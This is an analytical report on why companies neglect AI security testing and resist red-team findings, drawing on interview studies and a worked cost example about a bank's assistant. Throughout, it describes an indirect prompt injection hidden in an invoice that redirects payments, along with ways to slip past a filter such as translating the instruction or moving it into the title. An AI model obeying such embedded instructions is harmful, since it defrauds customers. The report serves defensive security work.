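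Many of the people Bieringer and colleagues interviewed described whole workflows, in which several models might pass data to one another inside a larger product, whereas academic research on attacks mostly examined single models. A red team needs knowledge of these workflows to test the bank's whole system, and the engineers have it even if they have never heard of evasion.

### What do people who build on language models know?

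Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals for *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*. Some were recruited at a 2023 conference, so the paper adds less recent evidence than its date suggests. Participants with a background in security were more likely to worry about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning made no statistically significant difference. This fits the interviews by Mink and colleagues. However, with only 12 people, the lack of a significant link means little, and the p-value for work experience in machine learning (0.056) was just above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

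*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) says that machine learning security still depends largely on what individual practitioners happen to know, partly because universities teach so little of it. This claim is based on earlier studies, so the situation may have changed since.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, who ranked possible projects by cost-effectiveness. They put an open collection of trusted tools, guidance and teaching material first, and specifications for top-tier AI red teaming second. Three years after the interviews about unreadable papers, leaders and experts still considered practical material a good investment. Some of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells red teaming, and their disclosure statement acknowledges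 that they could gain from the specifications. The statement does not list the collection among the recommendations that would benefit the company.

The people building AI systems have probably changed, because a software developer can now send requests to a commercial model without having trained one. Such a developer may know how to protect a database but not that an instruction in a customer's invoice can redirect an AI assistant. The data scientists of 2023 understood that a model gets some proportion of cases wrong, but a developer used to ordinary software may take one successful test as proof that the system works. Researchers have studied these developers much less closely than the data scientists.

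### What security specialists have to learn

Much of a security specialist's training predates AI-specific threats. The NICE framework, which educators use to describe cybersecurity work and skills, appeared before these threats became a concern, according to *AI Security Literacy*. Specialists also have to get used to failures that they can't reliably reproduce or trace to a single mistake, such as a badly configured permission.

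Many organisations seem to rely on what their security staff already know. Zeltser reports that respondents most often secured AI with general-purpose security tools and processes they already had, and least often with products made for AI security. Zeltser considers this a sensible first step but advises checking what the tools cover. At the bank, a scanner that looks for malicious code would miss an attack written as an English sentence in an invoice.

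AI red teams also have gaps. In the review that Sinha and colleagues cite, the papers on AI red teams reported no planning stage with the system's owner, no scanning and no analysis of vulnerabilities before the attack. These omissions can waste effort. For example, some researchers study jailbreaks, prompts that make a model break its own safety rules, without checking whether an attacker could find the same material through a web search.

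Sinha and colleagues think it would be easier, faster and cheaper to extend the security profession's methods to AI than to start again. That seems plausible, because rules of engagement and careful reporting take practice to learn. But theirs is a position paper with no experiment, so it doesn't show whether a penetration tester learns about models faster than a machine-learning engineer learns to attack software.

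### Can companies hire or train their way out?

Employers are asking for AI skills. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity job ads demanding AI skills double in a year* reports an analysis by the AI Workforce Consortium, which Cisco founded. In the G7 countries, 28.5% of cybersecurity job ads between October 2025 and March 2026 required AI skills, up from 14.2% a year earlier. These skills include Python and prompt writing as well as AI security, so an analyst who uses a chatbot to sort alerts could meet the requirement with no experience of attacking chatbots.

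Specialised jobs are also appearing. ITPro's *AI is changing team structures in cybersecurity and creating new roles* describes a SANS Institute list of new positions, including an AI governance lead with a salary of $240,000. The analyst Jon Oltsik predicts in Villamil (2026), *AI security skills gap widens across Black Hat USA*, that organisations will need AI penetration testers to examine agents. The bank may also have to compete with AI developers for security staff. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, an analysis of an AI safety job board, found that information security seemed to be a very important skill in AI labs.

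Beginners may find it harder to enter cybersecurity. *Hiring for the AI Era* (Coker, 2026) reports data from the same consortium showing that senior cybersecurity postings grew by 65% over the six months to March 2026, while junior ones grew by only 5.9%. Total postings rose by 9.5%, so either senior jobs are a small share of the total or the figures use different baselines. In a separate survey by ISC2, an association of security professionals, 56% said AI had reduced the need for entry-level staff. Kam Karaji, who directs cybersecurity for the NFL, the American football league, told Coker that people learned to think like an attacker by doing routine work. If AI takes over that work, experienced red teamers may become even scarcer in a few years.

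Courses are a slower way to build these skills, and it is hard to tell which ones work. Kakkad and colleagues built two capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which players break into a practice system to find a hidden "flag". In one, players poison a chatbot that learns from its own conversations. Students at Carnegie Mellon University found the exercises engaging, but that does not show that they could test a product.

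Training companies have had three years to create the certificates that Mink and colleagues could not find in 2023, but an employer would still have to ask what the exam measures. *AI Security Literacy* notes that no public dataset exists for measuring people's knowledge of AI security, and that authors propose frameworks first and validate them later, if at all. When hiring for a red-teaming job, the bank would learn more from giving candidates an afternoon to attack a practice assistant than from a certificate.

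### Do attacks in plain language require less skill?

Attacks on AI assistants require much less technical knowledge to get started than the attacks that dominated academic research, which involved calculating how to alter an image or a set of numbers. Anyone with a word processor can hide an instruction to the assistant in white text on an invoice. A bank's arrears expert can test the bank's assistant by posing as a desperate borrower, without knowing how the model works.

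Simple attacks existed before chatbots. One respondent to the survey by Grosse and colleagues had watched users post trial comments to learn what the company's spam and abuse filters would catch, then share the results. An interviewee in the study by Bieringer and colleagues described common criminals who exploited gaps in AI systems and had probably never heard of adversarial machine learning. The mathematics came partly from how researchers studied attacks, and engineers who found the papers unreadable could have started with cruder experiments.

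AI assistants may lower the barrier further. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) found that contestants who were good at using AI could often make up for gaps in their security knowledge. Some experts did worse with an assistant, because they struggled to get useful guidance from it or to check its answers. The contestants solved security challenges rather than attacking AI products, so the result may not fully apply to AI red teaming.

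Tools that make testing easier help fraudsters as much as the bank's staff. Red teamers also need to do more than get a strange answer from a model. If an employee spends an afternoon persuading the assistant to insult the bank's chairman, customers lose nothing. A tester with a threat model would ask what a stranger could make the assistant do to someone else's account, and would need to understand the surrounding software well enough to trace the attack from the invoice to the payment.

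The skills most likely to stay scarce are linking a model's odd behaviour to real damage and testing whether a fix works. If the developers block the phrase "replace the account number", a beginner uploads the old invoice, sees the attack fail and reports the problem as solved. A skilled tester tries again with the instruction translated into Spanish, split across two pages or moved into the document's title.

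## Why do product teams give security low priority?

A company may employ a skilled AI red teamer and still release its products untested, because a product team has to ask for the test, pay for it and leave time for it. Most teams would rather spend the time on features. Hermann, Peldszus and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploratory Study on the Engineering of Security Features*, interviewed 26 developers, architects, security engineers and project managers at 15 companies. Twenty-two regarded security as important but less important than functionality, and a developer of real-estate software gave the order of priority as "functionality, performance, security". Seven said that customers saw no business value in security.

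Mattukat, Langstrof and Lichter (2025) interviewed 19 specialists at 12 German companies for *Challenges in Developing Secure Software*. One manager said that customers never say they don't need security ("They are not that brave") but tend to put features first when they have to choose. The specialists mentioned organisational problems, such as cost, workload and conflicting priorities, more than 30 times, and a lack of experts or expertise only five times. This seems to contradict the surveys in which lack of knowledge came first, although the specialists also mentioned the complexity of the subject 32 times, and people who find a subject too complex may well lack knowledge.

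### Who is supposed to ask for security?

Product managers could change these priorities, since they decide what a product must do. In an hour-long online study, *It's not my responsibility to write them* (Naji, Reichmann and colleagues, 2025) asked 50 people in product-management roles to write requirements and then fill in a questionnaire. Security was not their top priority, but very few had failed to think of it, as only 10% wrote no security requirement and only 4% identified no security risk.

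Participants gave security low priority because they expected other people to handle it. Most saw security requirements as a responsibility shared with security experts, architects and developers, with no clear process and nobody in charge. More than half (54%) expected somebody to deal with security even if the requirements did not mention it.

Some of the model builders whom Mink and colleagues interviewed had the opposite expectation. They did the tasks that their role explicitly included, and one explained, "I just follow the protocols". A team with both attitudes would leave security work undone, because the product manager expects the engineers to think of it without a written requirement and the engineers wait for one. The two studies involved different people, so they don't show this happening at a single company, but their accounts are consistent with it.

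A requirement also has to be specific enough to test. The bank's red team can't check whether a product meets the requirement "The assistant must handle invoices securely". If the requirement is "The assistant must never change a payee's account number because of text in an uploaded document", the testers know what to attack and everyone knows when the product has failed. The 10% figure doesn't show how many of the other participants wrote requirements that a tester could use. Participants also had no release date to meet in the writing exercise, so they may have included security requirements that they would have cut at work.

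When Mink and colleagues asked who was responsible for protecting models, participants gave different answers. One named the security programmer, another the IT or security staff, and a third thought the company's owner would be responsible for a breach. A few people took responsibility without being told to, including an engineer who removed private information from a dataset because it seemed like the right thing to do. A company can't rely on this, because other engineers may not do the same.

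Developers of AI agents also often leave security to the language model, through vaguely worded instructions, or to users who cannot fully assess the risks, according to *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026). At the bank, this would mean telling the assistant to "ignore suspicious requests" and asking the customer to approve every step. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent systems in use and concluded that people still have to take part in security decisions, but that current methods often wear them out with requests for approval. An approval request that appears only when an invoice names a new payee is therefore likely to work better than one that appears 20 times a day.

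### Why separate teams miss the same attack

Attacks on AI systems often cross the boundaries between teams. Mink and colleagues give the example of a backdoor planted through the training data. One team collects the bad data, another may train the model on it, and the damage appears only after release, when someone uses the hidden trigger.

Many interviewees knew little about the work done before or after their own. Data scientists were unsure how colleagues had gathered or processed the data, and a data engineer knew little about the models that others would build with it. Several treated the data as safe because it was internal, without knowing whether anyone had checked it. A data scientist in banking had never worked on a project with the information security team.

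Secrecy can make this worse. An architect interviewed by Mattukat and colleagues described a customer whose policy was to tell people only what they needed to know, so its teams failed to share good security practices with one another.

The bank could easily repeat the pattern with its assistant. The team that extracts text from invoices may assume that the model will ignore any commands in the text. The team that adapts the model may assume that the extraction software removes hidden text, and the payments team may assume that every request from the assistant reflects a customer's wishes. Each assumption seems reasonable to the team making it. The invoice attack succeeds if all three are wrong, and no team sees enough of the system to notice that they are.

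### Deadlines, money and accuracy

Even people who took the threat seriously told Mink and colleagues that other goals would probably take priority. One engineer said projects ran on such short schedules that there was "no time nor energy" for defences. Another participant would have needed time just to learn about them. The data scientist in defence estimated that proper protection would take three or four very expensive specialists and millions of dollars a year, which a team on a tight budget could not afford.

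Some defences also make a model less accurate. This is often true of those with the strongest guarantees, which come with a mathematical proof that small changes to an input cannot alter the result. Suppose the bank's fraud model checks a million honest payments a month, and such a defence makes it wrongly block an extra 0.5% of them. The bank would annoy customers by blocking 5,000 more honest payments every month, while the attacks it had prevented would be hard to see or count.

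Participants disagreed about whether anyone would accept lower accuracy in exchange for better security. One thought customers would if an attack could wreck the whole project. Another said that accuracy mattered too much to a bank, because errors cost it money, and that the security staff would have to adapt rather than the modellers.

Fixing a flaw found by red teaming can lower a model's accuracy, although red teaming itself does not. A team that already knows it would reject such a fix has little reason to look for the flaw.

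### How testing habits break down

Language models disrupt the routines that software teams rely on to catch faults. Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, interviewed 26 people at Microsoft whose teams were adding language models to products. They also emailed a survey to 12,878 staff and received 332 responses, 182 of them to the questions about language models. Because fewer than 3% responded, the survey results may reflect unusually interested employees. The findings may also not apply to most other companies, which have far fewer testing staff than Microsoft.

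Software engineers usually write tests that code either passes or fails, and they expect it to pass them all. One interviewee's team argued repeatedly over what counted as a bug in a language model. Another interviewee didn't mind a model failing 63 cases in a benchmark, because the failures showed its limits, but often met engineers who thought it had to pass every case.

Either attitude could mislead the bank when the hidden instruction in an invoice works in three of 150 attempts. An engineer who insists on a perfect score may give up on the test, because no language model will achieve one, while an engineer who is used to tolerating failures may treat these three as no more serious than three clumsy sentences. The team needs to decide in advance which failures it can accept, and that decision is partly the product manager's.

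Testing also takes a lot of work. In the survey, 76.6% of respondents reported relying on manual effort, and 65.6% said that evaluations using language models were unreliable. Only 29.6% had tried running evaluations automatically on a schedule, although switching models or slightly changing a model's instructions can alter how a product behaves. Some teams skipped automation to move faster and later regretted it.

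Teams also can't rely on customer use to reveal problems. Privacy rules prevented Microsoft's developers from reading many customer conversations, so they had trouble seeing what had gone wrong. All the interviewed teams released new features to small groups first, usually starting inside the company. This catches many ordinary faults, but colleagues and trusted customers are unlikely to misuse a feature, for example by uploading a fraudulent invoice.

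Some interviewees were overconfident in their safeguards. One listed three: the model's training, an instruction to answer politely and avoid legal or medical questions, and a filter on the model's inputs and outputs. Nahar and colleagues regard only the filter as a real safeguard. Filters can also block harmless requests, and one team learned from a user's blog post that its feature was doing so.

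In the survey, 48% of respondents had tried red teaming for responsible AI, which looks for harms such as offensive output, and 59.8% had done some security evaluation. Yet Microsoft required every team to get approval from its Deployment Safety Board before releasing a feature built on a language model, and again after any significant change, and one interviewee described red teaming as part of the work before each approval. The 48% is probably not the share of products that had been red teamed, because the survey went to anyone who had contributed to a repository containing language-model code. Many of these people may never have prepared a release, and other groups at Microsoft also did red teaming.

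A compulsory review stops the product team from dropping checks to make room for a feature. It also slows releases, and 30.7% of respondents reported problems with lengthy, manual compliance work. One interviewee thought the heavy testing for responsible AI was happening "just because we are new", which suggests that enthusiasm for testing could fade as the technology becomes familiar. Nahar and colleagues did not measure whether the reviews made products safer.

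### What is a test worth to the bank?

A product manager's decision to skip a test may make sense for the company or only for the team. Some invented numbers for the bank's assistant illustrate the difference.

Suppose a red-team test costs $60,000 and delays the release by three weeks, at $40,000 a week in lost business. The whole bill is $180,000. There is a 30% chance that the assistant contains a serious flaw, and a 60% chance that the test finds the flaw if it is there. Without the test, the flaw would have a 20% chance of causing an incident that costs the bank $4 million. If the team repairs whatever the testers find, and repairs cost nothing, the test saves on average:

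0.3 × 0.6 × 0.2 × $4,000,000 = $144,000

The bank skips the test because $144,000 is less than $180,000. On these numbers the product manager is right, at least about the bank's own money. The $4 million excludes losses that the bank leaves its customers to bear.

Two-thirds of the cost comes from the delay. If the red team can work alongside the developers without delaying the release, the same test costs $60,000 and leaves the bank $84,000 better off. With a two-week delay, the bank would still gain $4,000.

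The result changes again if the team that pays for the test would bear only part of the loss. Suppose the $60,000 comes out of the product team's budget, but the team would bear only a quarter of the cost of an incident, and the fraud department, the lawyers and the rest of the bank would bear the rest. The test then saves the team an average of $36,000, which is less than the team pays for it. The team therefore skips the test even when it causes no delay, although the bank as a whole would gain from it.

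| Test | Cost | Average loss avoided | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release, for the whole bank | $180,000 | $144,000 | −$36,000 |
| Alongside development, for the whole bank | $60,000 | $144,000 | +$84,000 |
| Alongside development, for the product team | $60,000 | $36,000 | −$24,000 |

The test has an 18% chance of finding a serious flaw (0.3 × 0.6), so a repair costing $100,000 adds $18,000 to the average cost and reduces the bank's gain from $84,000 to $66,000. The $18,000 slightly overstates the extra cost, because the bank would have to make the repair anyway after an incident. Failed repairs would reduce the gain more. If only half of the repairs work, the average saving falls to $72,000, which no longer covers the test and the repairs.

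Repair costs also give the team a reason to avoid testing. If testers find a flaw and it isn't fixed, it will cost the bank an average of $800,000 (20% of $4 million), but the team only $200,000. A $300,000 repair is therefore worthwhile for the bank but not for the team, if the team has to pay for it. A product manager who expects to have to pay may prefer not to order the test.

The calculation is very sensitive to the chance of an incident, which nobody at the bank knows. If it were 25% instead of 20%, the test would break even despite the three-week delay. The product manager can price the delay fairly exactly, while the security specialist can only guess about the incident. The price of the delay is therefore likely to have more influence in a meeting about the release date.

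### Is low priority a mistake?

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue that real attackers mostly use simple tactics, and that companies have therefore had some reason to neglect the sophisticated attacks in academic papers. A gradient shows how a small change to each part of an input would affect a model's output, which lets an attacker calculate an efficient way to fool the model. Apruzzese and colleagues, some of whom worked at Meta and at security companies, think criminals usually have easier options.

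Their main evidence comes from a commercial system that detects phishing pages partly by examining logos and other images. In July 2022, the system marked as uncertain 9,174 pages that imitated commonly targeted sites. The researchers looked through about 4,600 of them until they had found 100 that might be deliberate attempts to confuse the system. These pages had blurred or cropped logos, altered company names and misspellings such as "Passwrd". The researchers could not rule out that someone had used a gradient to make them, but thought the changes did not require one.

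The sample could be missing the most effective attacks, simple or sophisticated, because it included only pages that the system could not classify confidently. A page that completely evaded detection would have received a confident "safe" score and never reached the researchers.

Real systems also protect their models with other defences. At Facebook, a spammer had to get past checks for automation, fake accounts and unusual activity as well as the models that classified the content. An attack that sends a model thousands of trial inputs might work in a laboratory but trigger Facebook's automation check. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) likewise suggests that practitioners may worry little about attacks because companies give outsiders little access to their models.

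Apruzzese and colleagues want companies to estimate what an attacker would gain and spend, then weigh the likely damage against the cost of a defence. They would count human effort as well as computing time. In a contest to fool phishing detectors, the winning pair sent only 320 queries but took 42 days to finish, while one person in third place needed 608 queries and 12 days. By the usual academic measure, the number of queries, the winners had the cheaper attack. (The pair deliberately waited to see what their rivals did, so they did not necessarily work for all 42 days.)

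The argument is mainly a reason to test for easy, likely attacks before rare and difficult ones, not a reason to skip testing altogether. The phishers had some success with crude tricks, and a red team could try many of them in an afternoon.

AI assistants have also weakened the case for giving security low priority. A bank's customers can talk to its assistant directly, and a fraudster can reach it through an invoice sent to a customer. This gives outsiders much more access than they had to a model inside a fraud-detection system. Attackers also don't need to compute gradients to use prompt injection. The reasoning of Apruzzese and colleagues implies that an attack that costs almost nothing and could redirect a payment should be among the bank's top security priorities.

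Evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows such attacks work on products in use. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) reports that Microsoft's security response centre ranks indirect prompt injection, the kind used in the invoice attack, among the most common techniques in real incidents. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) cites an August 2025 demonstration in which prompt injection made a commercial coding agent open network ports to the internet. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Swept AI, a company that does red teaming for clients, found deployed agents that would reveal and demonstrate their software tools after a single prompt.

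This evidence is much less useful for estimating how often companies suffer losses. Microsoft's ranking doesn't give a rate, a researcher's demonstration harms no one, and Swept AI has a commercial interest in finding problems. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* mentions a 2026 leak of 1.5 million access tokens from Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, but an ordinary configuration error can cause such a leak without anyone tricking a model. According to *Unmitigated?* (2026), Meta named prompt injection as a risk in its 2025 annual report, but companies have legal reasons to list every plausible risk. The bank still has no measured figure to replace the 20%.

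Giving security low priority is therefore reasonable for some products but hard to defend for others. If a team's model forecasts sales from the company's own records and no outsider can query it, the team can probably spend its time better elsewhere. The bank's assistant, however, reads documents from strangers and prepares payments. Excluding repair costs, a test that doesn't delay the assistant's release pays for itself even if an undiscovered flaw has only about an 8% chance of causing an incident.

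## Why do organisations resist red teams and their findings?

Some companies order a red-team test and then obstruct the testers or ignore their findings. Objections arise when a team reports a serious flaw in a product that is nearly ready. Hardly anyone in the field objects to testing in principle. In a survey that Ren and colleagues cite, 98% of experts on advanced AI agreed at least somewhat that leading labs should engage external red teams.

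The most detailed account comes from Ren and colleagues' interviews, which describe managers who resist unwelcome findings, organisations that test only for what a regulator will check, and testers who end up searching where the developers have already looked.

### Seventeen interviews in China

Ren and colleagues interviewed 17 people. Five were red teamers on the staff of technology companies, two worked for outside firms that attack clients' systems, and three were engineers who did red teaming on top of their main job. The other seven were five university researchers, a product manager, and an expert in risk and crisis management who had tested a government chatbot. Most were young and new to the work. Their average age was 26, and only two were women. Ren and colleagues found them through LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord, and then through introductions from earlier interviewees.

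A sample like this can show in detail how organisations fail to act on a finding, which a survey with fixed answers would probably miss, but not how often that happens, in China or anywhere else. People who recommend one another may share an employer or an outlook. Almost all the accounts also come from the testers' side. A junior tester may never learn why a manager stopped a test, and none of the managers the testers criticise gives their own account.

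### "Let the blue team win"

Eleven interviewees described red teaming that began after developers had built the software, and four described tests just before release. At that stage, a small flaw is a nuisance, but a flaw in the basic design means redoing finished work and delivering late. Ren and colleagues think this sets unspoken limits on what testers may challenge. A red teamer at one of the outside firms recalled that, on the fifth day of an exercise, the boss hinted that the testers should let the defenders win to save a great deal of trouble afterwards.

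Another outside tester worked on weather-prediction software. The red team found a back door, a hidden way into the system, that let them pause the sensors linked to the AI. They also generated false reports of weather disasters, with jokes and other entertaining touches. At first the leadership liked these reports and thought they could promote the product on social media.

The leaders changed their minds as the attacks went on and ordered the team to stop. The tester remembered them as furious and wanting the blue team to win. Several leaders then hinted that the team's way of testing was unsustainable. The testers had disabled some monitoring features and shown that they could force their way into the back-end systems. The defenders could not fix this because the weakness was in the architecture.

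It isn't clear who gave the order, because Ren and colleagues refer to "leadership" when they report the case and to "clients" when they discuss it. A client that stops a test is deciding about its own product, whereas a testing firm that stops one may be protecting a contract. It is also unclear whether the sensors were in use at the time. If they were, stopping the attack was sensible, since people rely on weather warnings. But concern for the public would not explain why the leaders wanted the blue team to win.

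The two outside testers may have been describing the same project, since both talked about false weather information and a red team of six. If so, the two strongest accounts of pressure from above come from a single project.

In a third, milder account, an engineer who tested an app for trying on clothes and make-up said that early results fell short of Apple's App Store standards, which put the team under a lot of pressure. Colleagues joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides. The testers could at least point to Apple's standards, which the director had not set and could not waive.

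### Why would a manager care who wins?

Ren and colleagues attribute much of the resistance to sunk costs, the money and effort a company has already spent on a design. These should not affect the decision whether to repair it, because the company can't recover them either way. The cost of the repair and the delay it causes are relevant, so a manager who objects to them may have a good case.

Sunk costs matter to the people who approved them. Suppose the bank's red team shows that no filter can make it safe for the assistant to prepare payments from uploaded invoices. The team has then also shown that an executive was wrong to approve the payment function a year ago. A report that the filter misses instructions in Spanish would not embarrass anyone senior, and somebody would probably fix the filter that week. Ren and colleagues similarly say that effective red teaming challenges development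 priorities and lines of accountability as well as code.

Scoring red-team exercises makes resistance worse. Ren and colleagues quote earlier work on conventional security, which found that red teams generally grade the defenders and that this often leads to blame-shifting, distrust and low morale. A manager who has to report the result to a superior has a reason to want the defenders to win, even though both teams are supposed to be making the same product safer.

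### Testing only for what the regulator checks

An organisation that looks only for what an authority will punish can accept every finding and still learn very little. Ren and colleagues call this "organizational mediocracy". The expert who tested the government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms compiled by government agencies and companies that monitor online content and public opinion. The testers wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would produce any of the terms.

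A social media platform used a similar method for an AI system that writes comments under users' posts. Four people split a list of keywords, and each monitored one share. They met to coordinate the work but discussed only the words on the list.

With a list of forbidden words, testers can't argue about the result, because the chatbot either produces a listed word or it doesn't, and they can easily repeat the test on a new version. But a language model can express a forbidden idea in permitted words, and many harms have nothing to do with vocabulary. The bank's assistant could pass a test with 5,000 keywords and still follow an instruction in an invoice to "please use the new account number below".

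An engineer at an e-commerce company said it would not be the least compliant company in AI safety, but "we'll aim to be the second least". The engineer reasoned that regulators were unlikely to single the company out because safety violations were common in the industry, and that the safest company would have to give its customers a worse experience. Ren and colleagues describe the remark as ironic, so it may be an exaggeration.

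If a regulator punishes only the least safe of ten companies, each company only has to be safer than one rival and has no reason to reach any particular level of safety. If all ten lower their standards together, none becomes more likely to face a penalty. The regulator could avoid this by setting a fixed standard and checking every company against it, but companies would then have a reason to test only for that standard.

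Competition adds to the pressure. The same engineer said that companies trying to catch up with the market leaders see security as avoiding mistakes and keeping their user traffic. Ren and colleagues add that such companies tend to spend their scarce computing power on making models more capable. Not everyone they interviewed worked this way. A team testing a psychological therapy product arranged for a counsellor to follow up when a test participant showed signs of distress, and regarded this as a duty.

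### When testers know the system too well

Red teamers who work alongside a model's developers learn how it was trained and which defences it has. One university researcher told Ren and colleagues that this makes testers less creative and leads them to look for bugs in the training method, where the defenders expect bugs to be. At the bank, developers might mention that they have trained the assistant to ignore white text on a white background. The testers could then spend a week on white text and never think of putting the instruction in the document's title.

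The expert on the government chatbot described a different constraint, in which a manager told the testers to use their imagination and avoid attacks published online because the engineers would already have fixed those. Ren and colleagues count this as another case of habit limiting the search, but the manager was asking for originality, and the mistake was to assume that the engineers had made the fixes.

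Developers often leave published weaknesses unfixed. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 104 papers on attacking generative AI and found that developers' public responses had been muted and most of the reported weaknesses persisted. In a rare exception, OpenAI made it harder to extract training data from ChatGPT, but only after the researchers who found the weakness published their paper, 90 days after first telling the company. A red team should therefore try the published attacks first, since criminals can read about them too.

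The evidence that closeness makes testers less effective is weak and rests mainly on one researcher's remark. Closeness also has benefits, because an outsider would need time to learn what the bank's payment function can do. Feffer and colleagues raise a more serious concern, that internal teams may never recommend blocking a release because of their conflicting interests. External teams may be more willing to recommend it, but they often have no power to block a release.

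### Do Western companies behave differently?

Several interview studies cover people who review AI products for fairness, safety and other harms at technology companies, mostly in the United States. Unlike red teamers, they often measure and advise rather than attack, but they too bring unwelcome news to product teams.

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, conducted 25 interviews, most of them with such staff. The interviewees generally found their colleagues friendly and willing to help, but one described constant pressure to get the product out. Product teams often consulted them only after training a model and shortly before releasing it, as in Ren and colleagues' account. A former engineer said that no vice-president wanted to speak up for a team that was delaying someone else's launch.

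Some managers saw no need for the work. A director at a large technology company told Ali and colleagues that ethical problems "rarely surface" because the company was well managed, and that there had been no reason to consult its fairness team. Academics had publicly criticised the same company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also asked ten product managers at large technology companies about their employers' responsible-AI teams. Six replied, and only one of them had heard of such a team.

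Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 AI-ethics professionals in the United States for *Minimum Viable Ethics*. Colleagues told a scientist who joined a high-priority project three months before its release, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures.

Ahlawat and colleagues also noticed that product teams resisted repairs much more than measurements. A measurement doesn't have to change anyone's plans, but a repair may remove a feature or take up engineers' time. In one dispute, an ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs of a generative AI product. The product team refused because it saw the function as an exciting selling point, but it offered to follow stricter advice elsewhere in the system. Interviewees at different companies said that people inside had already known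 about some problems that made the news after a release, but had not prioritised them.

Minimum compliance also occurs in the United States. Product teams were most persuaded by the argument that a law required the change or soon would, and one interviewee said that a single lawyer could override any number of unhappy executives. Problems rarely got attention if no law covered them and they didn't affect the quality of the product. Companies also liked quick fixes. One rushed out a company-wide list of blocked words before public demonstrations of new products, and the list broke other systems.

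These parallels suggest that late testing, pressure to release and minimum compliance are not specific to China. The state's role in compiling the forbidden words probably is specific to China, at least compared with the United States. American interviewees also described being politely ignored more often and facing furious leaders less often, but this may be because their jobs were different. A red team that breaks into a system in front of its builders is harder to ignore than a reviewer's advice.

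### Do conventional security testers meet the same resistance?

Resistance to security testing is older than generative AI. Developers of ordinary software also put features first, and the evidence on blame-shifting comes from conventional red teams. Feffer and colleagues cite a warning from earlier security literature that a red-team exercise "is not an audit" and people who treat it as one may share less about their weaknesses. At the bank, developers who expect the report to affect their bonuses might not tell the red team that they never tested the payment function with a forged invoice.

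Conventional testers are in a firmer position, however, because when their work is part of a compulsory check, they don't have to persuade a product manager to allow it. Singh and colleagues describe red teaming in the military, cybersecurity and the fight against disinformation as a mature practice that industry security standards often require. Most of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed had no comparable formal process, and many looked to privacy and security checks as a model.

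Managers who are reluctant to act on a red team's findings also have better arguments when the system uses AI. Ethics staff interviewed by Ali and colleagues said that when they recommended tools for measuring fairness, engineers asked what score they had to reach, 80% or 85%, and there was often no clear answer. Managers can dispute whether a chatbot's reply was harmful far more easily than they can deny that an intruder copied the customer database. Many weaknesses of AI models also have no known fix, so testers may only be able to suggest a partial defence or removing the feature. The resistance seems much the same as in ordinary software, but it is harder to overcome when people can argue about both the problem and the solution.

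### Fear of disclosure

Companies also worry about who else will learn what the testers found. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people, 21 of them based in the United States, at 19 organisations. Many said responsible AI could be a "taboo topic" at work, and that their organisations acted mainly when the media or regulators pushed them. A data scientist who had seen ethical problems said people "weren't open for scrutinization". Others hoped for a culture in which fear of scrutiny no longer kept outsiders from reviewing the work.

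Fear of bad publicity can also help testers. Some of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees won support by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. But the same fear gives a company a reason to hide a flaw, which is usually cheaper in the short run than fixing it.

Some secrecy is justified. CSET notes that details of a test may reveal proprietary information, and that explaining how a company looks for vulnerabilities carries security risks. Feffer and colleagues accept that published attacks could inspire real attackers. They examined six well-known red-teaming exercises, five run by AI companies and one at DEF CON. Only half led to the publication of specific examples of harmful behaviour, although one release contained 38,961 attacks. None of the organisers disclosed the full monetary cost of their exercise. That information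 would be of little use to an attacker, so security can't explain all the secrecy.

Confidentiality also makes it hard for researchers to study how companies treat red-team findings. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 professionals to get 25 interviews, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. The evidence may therefore leave out the companies that guard their findings most closely.

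### Can a company's own tests be used against it?

A recent lawsuit shows that this fear is realistic. New Mexico sued Meta in 2023, accusing it of ignoring internal data that predators were using its platforms to reach children. Jurors weighed a $2 billion fine, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Jurors Weigh $2 Billion Fine in New Mexico Kid Safety Trial*. New York University professor Damon McCoy, an expert witness, cited Meta's internal tests of its chatbots. In those tests, the chatbots violated Meta's content policies up to 67% of the time, according to NYU's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*.

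Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026) reports failures found before the product was released. Tests are meant to find such failures at that stage, yet the results still became evidence against the company. A cautious lawyer at another organisation might conclude that it is safer not to record such results.

Other court filings in the case allege that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, approved minors' access to companion chatbots although safety staff had warned that the bots could enable sexual or romantic interactions, according to a Reuters report relayed by Storyboard18, a trade publication. If the allegation is true, the staff did their job and the decision was made above them. The written warnings would also make it much harder for Meta to say that nobody had foreseen the problem.

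The bank faces the same choice on a smaller scale. Suppose the red team reports that the hidden instruction worked in three of 150 attempts, the bank releases the assistant anyway, and a customer loses £9,000 to a forged invoice. The customer's lawyer could use the report to show that the bank knew about the flaw. If the bank had repaired the flaw, the report would probably help its defence. A written finding is therefore most dangerous to a company that doesn't intend to act on it, which gives such a company the strongest reason not to test.

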